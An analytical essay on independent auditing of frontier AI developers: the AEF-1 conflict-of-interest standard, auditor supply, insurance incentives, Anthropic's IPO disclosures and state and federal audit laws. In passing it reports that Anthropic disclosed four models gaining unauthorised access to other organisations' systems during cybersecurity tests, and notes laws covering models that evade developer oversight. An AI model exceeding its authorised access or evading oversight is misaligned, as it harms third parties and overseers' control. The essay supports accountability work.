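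### What does AEF-1 require?

Until someone changes who pays the auditors, much of the protection against conflicts of interest has to come from disclosure. The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, whose other founding members were AVERI, METR, the research organisation RAND, SecureBio, Princeton's HAL group, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs.

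AEF-1 is a standard with a checklist for outside evaluations. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company, and must be free to choose their own methods. Readers should be able to learn who did the evaluation, what it covered, how the company limited access, and what the company would not let the evaluators publish. The AI Evaluator Forum added in its September letter that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators they bring inside, but the letter still allows ordinary fees.

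Bak-Coleman (2026) made the sharpest criticism in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, arguing that AEF-1 makes evaluations look independent when they are not. In Bak-Coleman's invented example, a man co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. The siblings have asked their father to invest in the company, and he funds the evaluation organisation through his charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

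The example is exaggerated, but it illustrates specific gaps. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid competitors from controlling them. It is also lenient about family and friends, and it lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

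The forum could fix most of this by adding a few questions to the checklist. An evaluator can easily state whether anyone on the team has worked for the company in the past two years or is discussing a job there. Donors' investments are harder to disclose, because an evaluator may not know what its donors own, but it could ask the largest ones and publish their answers. AVERI also does not disclose whether its employee donors hold shares.

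Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot stop companies from using future access as leverage. This is true of any standard that evaluators write for themselves. Evaluators can disclose that they hope to return, but only the company or a law can guarantee them future access. Bak-Coleman goes too far in claiming that the industry has clearly captured these evaluations. METR, a founding member, published a report that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, although one tough report does not show how many others evaluators have softened.

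### Shares, job changes and a shortage of auditors

Strict rules on conflicts of interest are hard to adopt because specialist evaluators are few, and many of the other experts have worked for the AI companies or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose weaker rules for most members of an audit team than for its leader. The lead auditor should own no shares directly in the company, but other members could own some if they disclosed them.

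Indirect ownership is almost impossible to avoid, because an ordinary index fund may hold shares in an AI company or in one of its investors. A small indirect holding is unlikely to affect anyone's judgement. The risk is greater for a former employee who has most of their savings in one company, and who may be unable to sell quickly if the company is private. Disclosure alone seems too weak in that case, even for a junior member of the team. The auditor could at least exclude that person from any decision about the verdict.

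Job changes raise a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, but their paper does not say how long these should last. Brundage left OpenAI 15 months before AVERI's launch, so a two-year rule would have kept him from leading an audit of OpenAI at that point. The paper suggests that if long periods would exclude too many experts, recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question.

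That would let an auditor use someone's knowledge of how a company trains its models without giving that person control of the conclusions. It could also let a respectable lead auditor put their name to work that former insiders had really done. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings personally, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

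A cooling-off period for auditors who leave to join AI companies would make the job offer in Bak-Coleman's example less tempting, because the auditor couldn't accept it for a year or two. But young engineers may hesitate to join an audit firm if it means giving up the best-paid jobs in the field for a while. Audit firms would probably have to pay more to attract them, which is another reason to find a reliable source of funding.

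Brundage and colleagues want to increase the supply of auditors by training academics, including graduate students, who have many of the necessary skills and could use the extra income. The paper also proposes an accreditation programme. Its basic level would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further qualifications in subjects such as alignment, information security and biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation through their qualified staff and quality-control systems. People without accreditation could still do limited jobs, such as technical analysis, and learn as they work.

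The paper leaves it to the "AI evaluation ecosystem" to establish this programme. Existing evaluators know best what the work requires, but if they set it up, they would be deciding who may compete with them, and they might define competence by their own methods. Public authorities have begun to take an interest. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, and California is working out who may verify AI there.

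If accreditation is too easy to get, companies can hire weak auditors, but if it is too hard, they may have no one to hire. The EU's code of practice asks companies that sign it to use independent external evaluators only if they can find qualified ones, so they could truthfully report that they found nobody. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits while lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls. Demand could therefore grow well before there are enough competent auditors to meet it.

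### Legal protection for auditors

Lawsuits could reduce the supply of auditors further. Suppose an auditor charges Larkspur $1 million and reports, in good faith, that the company's safeguards are poor. Larkspur's shares fall, and it sues the auditor for $500 million. Even a 1% chance of losing has an expected cost of $5 million, five times the fee. A sensible firm would turn the job down, and would be most likely to do so with the riskiest companies, where an audit would do the most good.

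Independent researchers, who test models without a contract, risk losing their accounts or facing legal action from the company. Tests that try to make a model misbehave can look like misuse and may break the company's terms of service.

Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors", which protect people from these consequences if they follow certain rules. Testers would have to act in good faith, report weaknesses responsibly and not steal or misuse sensitive information. The protection would cover account closures as well as lawsuits. AI companies could offer much of it now by promising in their contracts and on their websites not to retaliate, as many software companies already do for people who report security flaws.

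To be protected in a dispute, an auditor would have to show that it had met the conditions, so even an auditor that had met them could face large legal bills. But unconditional immunity would be worse, because it would also protect an auditor that had barely looked at the evidence.

Some people want to protect the AI companies as well, by limiting their liability if they agree to audits. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as broad immunity in return for a shallow audit by unqualified people. Someone harmed by a model might then be unable to sue either the developer or the auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology similarly feared that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

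### Who would check the auditors?

Accreditation shows that an auditor was competent when it qualified, but someone also has to check the quality of its later audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend creating a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB to do this. It would set standards for AI auditors, inspect their work and publish analysis of the market. It could also fine bad auditors, withdraw their accreditation and refer serious violations for enforcement.

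A private body with public powers can pay its staff more than a government agency can, which matters when it supervises a highly paid industry. The government would have the final say on its standards, to give them some democratic authority. The United States already has such bodies, including FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the electricity grid.

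One way to inspect an audit is to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access. In AI, the two can disagree even if both did their jobs well. The company may have changed its system between the audits, and Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input can produce different outputs depending on the model's version, its settings or chance. Suppose that Larkspur's chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 2% of a certain kind of question, and each auditor asks 100 of them. Each auditor has about a 13% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. In roughly 23% of cases, one auditor will see at least one and the other will see none. Punishing every such disagreement would punish a lot of good work, so an inspector would have to examine the auditors' methods and records as well as their conclusions.

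Inspection does not guarantee good audits either, as the deficient audits found by the PCAOB show. It is hard to know how many more audits would have been deficient without its inspections, but they at least let the public know there is a problem.

The body itself could come under the influence of the people it supervises. Brundage and colleagues would give a significant share of board seats to people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. To protect the body from any one government, they would vary its funding and let several governments appoint and remove board members.

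These safeguards have drawbacks. People from outside both industries are less likely to understand the technical arguments and may come to rely on staff who hope to work in those industries later. Several governments may struggle to agree on a board, let alone approve standards quickly enough to keep up with AI. The power to fine auditors or end their careers has to come from some country's law, which makes it hard to give foreign governments much control. National bodies that recognise one another's inspections would probably be more realistic, at least at first.

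All this requires legislation. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want independent watchdogs to report at least quarterly on the number and quality of audits, including whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Their proposal would let AI companies help fund this work, although AVERI itself would not accept such money.

AVERI hopes to do some of this checking, but it belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum along with METR, Transluce and others whose work it would have to grade. Its staff also helped write the standard it would use to grade them. Its criticism would be more convincing if AVERI published its scoring rules in advance and let someone outside the forum review its judgements of fellow members.

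## Will customers, insurers and investors demand audits?

Supervising auditors only helps if companies hire them, and AVERI cannot require them to. Much therefore depends on whether customers, insurers and investors demand audits. Brundage told Kahn at the launch that any of these groups might push companies into audits without a new law, and that insurance in particular was "moving quickly". In 2026 insurers acted quickly, but mostly to exclude AI from their ordinary policies.

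### How the pressure could work

A bank that builds a customer service agent on a frontier model can't inspect the model itself, so it would benefit from an audit shared with other customers. If 1,000 such firms each spent $20,000 investigating the developer, that $20 million would pay for several audits. The bank's own clients have the same problem. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a firm like the bank would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model, so a demand for assurance anywhere in the chain should eventually reach the developer. But a single bank has little leverage over a company with thousands of customers, so the demand would have to come from large buyers or from many small ones asking for the same thing.

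Investors worry about liabilities they can't see, such as a stolen model or a coming lawsuit. Someone about to invest a billion dollars can ask for an audit before signing. Brundage told Kahn that a publicly traded company that had never hired safety auditors might face shareholder lawsuits or prosecution if something went wrong and its share price fell sharply. One company's accident can also hurt the rest of its industry (the founding paper's example is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident), so an investor with money in several AI companies has some reason to want audits at all of them.

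Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, with accredited auditors checking for stated risks at a stated assurance level. The terms would be strictest in fields such as health and defence. They also want government contracts to require frontier developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks, which would involve insurers too.

Insurers need data to set a premium, the price of a policy. They have decades of claims for house fires but very few for frontier AI, and developers know far more about their models than insurers do. If an insurer charges every developer the same average premium, those that know they are careful will find it too expensive and leave. Those that remain are riskier, so the insurer has to raise the premium, and more leave. Economists call this adverse selection. Brundage and colleagues think adverse selection will prevent meaningful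 cover until audits give insurers enough information. They point out that early cyber insurance struggled until standardised security assessments supplied enough data.

They also hope that premiums will give the public a single, constantly updated measure of how risky AI is. That could work for the risks that policies cover, if insurers let outsiders see what they charge.

### When does an audit pay for itself?

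Suppose an insurer covers businesses that use AI agents and pays $2 million whenever an agent does serious damage. Each year this happens to 1% of the businesses using a well-protected model and 5% of those using a poorly protected one. Half the businesses use each kind, and the insurer can't tell which models are well protected. Leaving aside its other costs and profit, it has to charge every business 3% of $2 million, or $60,000 a year.

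Larkspur, the invented AI company from earlier examples, then pays $1.2 million for a thorough audit. Every well-protected model passes this kind of audit, but so do a quarter of the poorly protected ones, so eight of every ten models that pass are well protected. The average chance of damage among models that pass is 1.8%, so the insurer can charge each of Larkspur's customers $36,000 a year, saving each of them $24,000. If Larkspur has 50 insured customers, their combined savings equal the price of the audit within a year.

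| Situation | Premium without a pass | Premium with a pass | Customers needed to cover the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few models audited; thorough audit for $1.2 million | $60,000 | $36,000 | 50 |
| Every model audited; thorough audit for $1.2 million | $100,000 | $36,000 | 19 |
| Few models audited; shallow audit for $450,000 that passes three-quarters of the poorly protected models | $60,000 | About $54,300 | 79 |

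The shallow audit costs less but is worse value, because the insurer learns so little from a pass. The second row shows how audits could spread once they had started. When every developer has tried to pass, the insurer knows that a model without a pass is poorly protected, and charges its users the full $100,000.

However, Larkspur pays for the audit while its customers get the savings. It recovers only what it can add to its prices or earn from new business. If that came to half of the savings, it would need 100 insured customers instead of 50 to break even. The insurer would also want evidence that models that pass cause fewer losses. There have been too few audits to provide any, so somebody may have to pay for the first ones before insurers offer a discount.

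### What insurers did in 2026

This arithmetic fails if the policy excludes damage by AI. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that more and more American insurers were asking state regulators to let them use three standard exclusions for generative AI, which produces things such as text, images and code. The exclusions come from ISO, which writes policy wording for the industry. The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from a business's general liability cover. Another removes only personal and advertising injury. The third concerns injuries and damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

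Rosanes (2026) reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that insurers had 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by late August, and that no state-approved product replaced the lost cover. Other policies don't mention AI at all, and Rosanes (2026) wrote in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this silence could leave claims in dispute in a divided market with no clear standard. Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that the exclusions were still spreading in November, including to policies that cover professional mistakes, and that most clients had not checked their cover.

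ISO's parent company describes the exclusions as applying to generative AI in general, so a business that chooses an audited model loses the same cover as one that doesn't, and gets no discount for the audit. But a business that knows it has lost cover has a new reason to ask its supplier hard questions, or to buy a specialised policy from an insurer that may want an audit. This is partly why Brundage and colleagues urged governments to approve or reject insurers' requests for exclusions quickly. They reasoned that people respond to a risk once they know they bear it. Exclusions will not have that effect if most businesses have not read the new clause.

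Erin Kenneally, whose start-up DLTASKOP wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding coverage for it. She also said that standard cybersecurity controls had not helped in 92% of AI incidents. If that is even roughly right, insurers can't just reuse their existing security checklists, and anyone who sells AI audits would benefit. DLTASKOP would benefit too, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

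AIUC, the specialist insurer that donates to AVERI, comes closest to the arrangement in the example. Brundage and colleagues cite its proposed underwriting standard as a way for insurers to give better terms to businesses that build on audited models. It is unclear how many insurers now do this, or how large the discount is. AIUC's certification covers AI agents, so the demand it creates may affect only the firm that makes the agent, not the developer of the model.

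### Customers and government buyers

There is even less evidence about customers. The accountants' joint product with AIUC suggests that some firms expect businesses to pay for assurance about agents, but offering a product is weak evidence of demand for it. It is unclear whether any large customer has turned down a frontier model because it was unaudited, or whether any government has made a frontier AI audit a condition of purchase. The White House accord is the clearest sign of government pressure, but it relies on voluntary promises by the companies rather than on government purchasing.

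Some contracts may reduce customers' interest in audits. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's stock market filing disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses with no maximum amount. These shift the risk of the covered losses from customers to Anthropic, its insurers and its shareholders.

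### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 was a good test of Brundage's expectations about investors. The company had published its prospectus, which describes the business to potential shareholders, on 26 October. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that the risk warnings ran to more than 90 pages, about a third of the document. They came to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. One warning was that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

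Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. An auditor could check this claim against the logs. An independent accountant has to audit the financial statements in an American prospectus, but nobody has to audit its statements about safety. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate.

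The long list of warnings weakens Brundage's argument about lawsuits. Shareholders will find it harder to accuse a company of hiding a risk it described at length, and writing a warning costs much less than an audit. They could still sue over a specific statement that turned out to be false, such as the one about the four models, so a careful company might want an auditor to confirm its specific statements. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained instead that the filing included little about the risks to everyone else, and called for a second prospectus addressed to the public. That would be a natural document for a safety auditor to check.

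Anthropic's S-1 filing mentions outside scrutiny. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators unilaterally but will take the other steps it has proposed for slowing AI development only if the whole industry does. No evidence has emerged that investors asked for the evaluators. When Anthropic announced them in October, it cited its wish to be publicly accountable, a promise it had made in September and the White House accord. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, scored Anthropic's governance before the listing, but the open questions it raised on governance were about the company's legal structure and who would control it.

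Ordinary shareholders could not have forced an audit anyway. A single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. Investors who want an audit can argue for one, sue or sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders. This arrangement could also protect an audit programme from shareholders who thought it too expensive.

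Two weeks before the listing, investors got an independent report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. That speedup matters to shareholders as well as to people worried about safety because, in Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic's core business plan is AI that builds better AI. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is fair, since competitors also read such reports, but the removal left investors to take METR's word for the conclusions when METR itself was very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

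Share prices show little sign that investors reward good safety grades. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Anthropic then gained more than $900 billion in value. Anthropic also raised $30 billion in February 2026, the same month it dropped its commitment to pause development under certain conditions. But its sales were growing very fast, which could easily have hidden a modest penalty for the lower grades. Investors might also take an audit more seriously than an outside rating, because the auditor would have read the company's files.

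### Where market pressure runs out

Brundage and colleagues concede that market pressure may not be enough to bring about audits. Some developers care little about selling to businesses, and some hardly sell anything. Their example is Safe Superintelligence Inc., which has not prioritized releasing products. It has no large customers who could demand an audit, or whose insurers could, so only its investors could demand one.

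Others may gain by cutting corners, at least in the short run. The fee is probably the smallest part of an audit's cost. Suppose Larkspur has revenue of $20 billion a year and an audit delays a new model by a month. If the delay costs it even 5% of that month's sales, it loses about $83 million, roughly 70 times the $1.2 million fee. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that further safety testing might delay or prevent a release and hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Running the audit alongside development would avoid much of the delay, unless the auditors found a problem.

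Catastrophes are the hardest case, because a company can't lose more than it has. If Larkspur were worth $100 billion and had a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm would be $1 billion a year, but its owners would expect to lose only $100 million a year. Even rational owners would therefore spend too little on prevention and audits.

Insurance can't close this gap if insurers won't sell enough coverage. Anthropic warns in its filing that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident. According to Sellers, Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Brundage and colleagues see government purchasing as a middle option between leaving audits to the market and requiring them of everyone, but even strict purchasing rules would not apply to a developer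 that sells nothing to the government.

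## What do laws now require?

A law can require audits of companies that customers, insurers and government buyers can't influence. When AVERI launched in January 2026, no American law required a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor. By December, Illinois had a law requiring this from 2028, California had rules for auditors but didn't require companies to hire them, and several bills were before Congress. AVERI endorsed the Illinois law and has supported the main federal bill with some reservations.

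### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) reported in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. AVERI had earlier endorsed other Illinois bills, including Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which combined third-party audits with child protection plans for chatbots, whereas SB 315 deals only with catastrophes. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 too, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Its support may have mattered more to legislators than AVERI's, since OpenAI is one of the companies that will be audited.

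The requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines as companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. These tests are easy to apply, but they leave gaps. AVERI's founding paper defines the frontier by capability, and a company that learned to train an equally capable model with fewer calculations than the threshold would escape the Illinois law. Safe Superintelligence has little to sell, so it would probably escape the law too, and market pressure can't easily influence it either.

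#### What the auditors check

From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only incidents to which a model contributes by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

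This requirement is much narrower than the founding paper's proposal. The auditors of Larkspur, the invented AI company from earlier examples, would have no legal duty to ask whether its chatbot makes teenagers dependent on it, or how often its agent deletes customers' files.

Within that limit, the company's framework must describe how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the weights, who is responsible for what, and how it responds to serious incidents. The framework must also cover models that only the company's staff use, including the risk that such a model gets around the company's oversight. Larkspur's auditors would therefore have to ask about the engineers' unfinished model, which the six-week test of its chatbot missed.

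The auditors check compliance with the whole section of the Act that contains these rules. That section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements that the company made in good faith. Read literally, the section requires the auditors to consider whether Larkspur's public claims are true, which is close to what Brundage and colleagues mean by verification.

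#### Access and independence

Auditors can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including the unredacted versions of anything the company has published under the Act. The company can make them work on its premises and restrict their notes and copies. The Act doesn't mention interviews, tests of models or records of computing use. Larkspur could dispute an auditor's claim that computing records are necessary materials, and the Act provides no mediator to settle the matter quickly.

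Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor. The Act doesn't expressly stop an auditor from selling consulting to the same company, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron. However, the Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which may restrict this. The lead auditor has to sign the results, as Brundage and colleagues recommended.

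The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material departures from the rules, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information.

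This gives the public more than the summary proposed in AVERI's founding paper. But regulators may see less than under the paper's proposal, which would give them the full report in some cases. In Illinois, the company sends officials the redacted version, and anything more they ask to see is also redacted. The Act exempts unredacted reports from public records requests, though, so lawmakers apparently expected the state to obtain some of them.

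#### Penalties and timing

A company that fails to get an audit, or breaks its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue. Larkspur, with revenue of $20 billion a year, takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The founding paper puts the price of an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, so the penalty for skipping the first audit might be no more than the price of the audit. The attorney general could perhaps treat the missing audit and the missing report as separate violations, but bad publicity would probably still worry Larkspur more than the penalties.

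The first reports could be slow to appear. The duties to follow a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, so an auditor who started then would have no record of compliance to examine. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The public might not see an audit covering a full year of compliance until 2029.

#### Which assurance level is this?

The Act doesn't specify an assurance level or a minimum length for the audit. A few weeks of reading documents might satisfy it. That would be roughly the document review in AAL-1 without the model tests. A conscientious auditor would have to do more, because it is hard to judge whether a head of safety has real authority without talking to people and sampling decisions. That would resemble the governance part of an AAL-2 audit.

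Nothing in the Act would require an audit to reach AAL-3. Larkspur's auditors could report that the company had substantially complied without being able to tell whether it had secretly trained another model. Requiring each report to state its assurance level would make the law clearer and cost almost nothing.

### California and the other states

Latham & Watkins noted that Illinois copied much of its law from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Those laws, from September and December 2025, require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Legislators in both states had considered an audit requirement. New York initially passed one similar to Illinois's, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*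 (2026), but the final law left it out.

SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check what the companies claim. In a November study of the law, Singer and colleagues concluded that California would need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. By then, the state had begun to regulate the people who would do this work.

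California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", meaning an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

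No company has to buy an audit, as legislators made clear in amendments on 24 August. BSA, the software industry's trade association, welcomed the amendments in a letter but still opposed the bill. The amendments also removed a proposed standards commission and instructions for the state to develop both minimum and "advanced" safety standards. According to an earlier California State Assembly analysis, a covered audit could originally have measured a model against an advanced safety standard. Now it can only measure compliance with state law. For a frontier developer, that mostly means SB 53, which has the company write its own safety framework.

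According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, SB 813 still requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for the verification organisations. The groups' work could make audits more consistent, but it won't determine how safe a model has to be. The registry could also open a year after the Illinois audits begin, so the first auditors to carry out legally required audits may have no official qualification.

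Virginia is the third state in that comparison. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI verifiers and recommend a law. Massachusetts, which was not one of the three states, has been considering an audit provision.

California may soon go further. On 7 December, a member of the State Assembly introduced AB 1, which *ASSURE Act* (Office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) describes as a bill on safety standards, review and enforcement. According to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026), the bill would put outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

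| Law or code | Status in early December 2026 | Must companies use outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits start in January 2028 | Yes, for a yearly audit of compliance |
| California SB 53 | Law since 2025 | No audit; companies publish their safety frameworks |
| New York RAISE Act | Law since 2025 | No audit; companies publish their safety frameworks |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; registry due by January 2029 | No, but those who hire an auditor for a covered audit will have to use a registered one |
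| California AB 1 (ASSURE Act) | Introduced on 7 December | Yes, if it passes |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law; study under way | No |
| EU code of practice | In use | Companies that sign it agree to outside tests of models, with exceptions |

### Europe's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the only item in the table that already commits companies to outside evaluation. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if they look for qualified evaluators and find none, or if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process.

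Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. For Larkspur the maximum would be $600 million, so it has a far stronger financial reason to follow the European rules than the Illinois ones.

The European evaluators mostly study a model, whereas the Illinois auditors will check whether the company follows its framework. Neither amounts to the audit that AVERI wants, but the two complement each other. The evaluators might find that Larkspur's chatbot can help with a cyberattack, and the auditors could then check whether Larkspur responded as its framework requires. This would work best if the company had to give each group the other's unredacted report.

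### What Congress might do

In July 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. They had spent seven weeks revising an earlier draft in response to criticism. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits, and report serious incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, according to *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office.

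AVERI called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date" but asked for clearer audit provisions and for state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, had worried about the earlier draft but praised the new one for its stronger auditing rules and narrower override of state law. Trahan's office selected these comments to promote the bill, though they include useful, specific reservations. OpenAI also supports the bill. In September it urged Congress to make safety requirements "mandatory" and "capability-based", Xinhua reported.

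Congress could stop the Illinois audits from ever happening by overriding state law, which lawyers call preemption. If it cancelled the state laws in 2027 and the Commerce Department took until 2029 to write its own audit rules, Larkspur would not need the audit that Illinois law would have required in 2028. AVERI's request would close this gap by keeping the state requirement in force until the federal one began.

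Illinois law already provides a way to avoid duplicate audits. The state can let companies comply with a federal law instead if that law's requirements are equivalent or stricter and include independent audits. A federal law that required only transparency would not qualify, so Congress would have to expressly override the Illinois law to end its audit requirement.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected to the override and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The second objection matters for audits because an auditor may never learn about a document the company withholds unless an employee mentions it. Illinois protects employees who report violations to the state.

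By early December, the FRONTIER Act had been revised so that it would no longer override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but it was still a bill and contained no binding federal safety standards. Its auditors would therefore take most of their criteria from companies' own frameworks, which is much the same problem auditors have in Illinois.

Two other proposals rely more on the government. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This resembles licensing individual models, which Brundage thinks will rarely be right. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

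Anthropic drafted its own bill, which was confidential until Politico published it in October. The draft would not have required evaluators to have a licence. Letting anyone act as an evaluator would ease the shortage of auditors, but it would also let a company hire a weak one. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

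A more modest bill, the VET AI Act, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators, according to Senator Shelley Moore Capito's office. The bill would not require anyone to hire an evaluator, but the mandatory schemes badly need such guidelines.

Many advocacy groups want Congress to do much more. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for mandatory, independent audits. They also asked Congress to have the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards, and to let states add stricter rules. If Congress agreed, auditors could judge companies against an external standard, which neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act gives them.

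### The case against mandatory audits

#### Cost

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, opposed SB 315 in May. It argued that money spent on compliance can't be spent on improving a company's AI or on safety research. The audit fee is a small part of the cost of compliance. Even a company just over the $500 million threshold would spend only 0.2% of its revenue on a $1 million audit, and Larkspur would spend 0.005%.

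The time of senior engineers and safety staff could cost more, especially in a small company, and the people answering the auditors' questions might otherwise be finding flaws in the model. But Illinois doesn't make a company wait for its audit before releasing a model, so Larkspur would avoid the month's delay that cost it $83 million in an earlier example, unless the auditors found something it chose to fix first.

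#### No standards to apply

NetChoice also complained of "non-existent auditors with undefined standards". A company could face penalties from January 2028 without knowing what it must do to pass an audit. BSA similarly argued in California that a state scheme is premature while national and international standards are still developing.

This objection has a lot of truth in it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment but calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what their makers intend. There is also little agreement on which risks matter most.

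But the Illinois audit depends less on such measurements than NetChoice implies. An auditor doesn't need a perfect test for dangerous abilities to check whether Larkspur published its framework, followed its own procedure before a release, and gave its head of safety the promised power to stop one. The penalty for a first violation also depends on its severity. The objection would be much stronger against a law that required auditors to certify models as safe.

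The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, offers a more moderate alternative in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Illinois has largely taken this approach and added somebody to check that the disclosures are accurate, which makes sense if the disclosures are valuable.

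#### Auditing the paperwork

Critics can also object that the audits will be too weak. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights emphasised that companies will write the frameworks they are audited against. Illinois also penalises a company for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a good reason to keep their promises vague.

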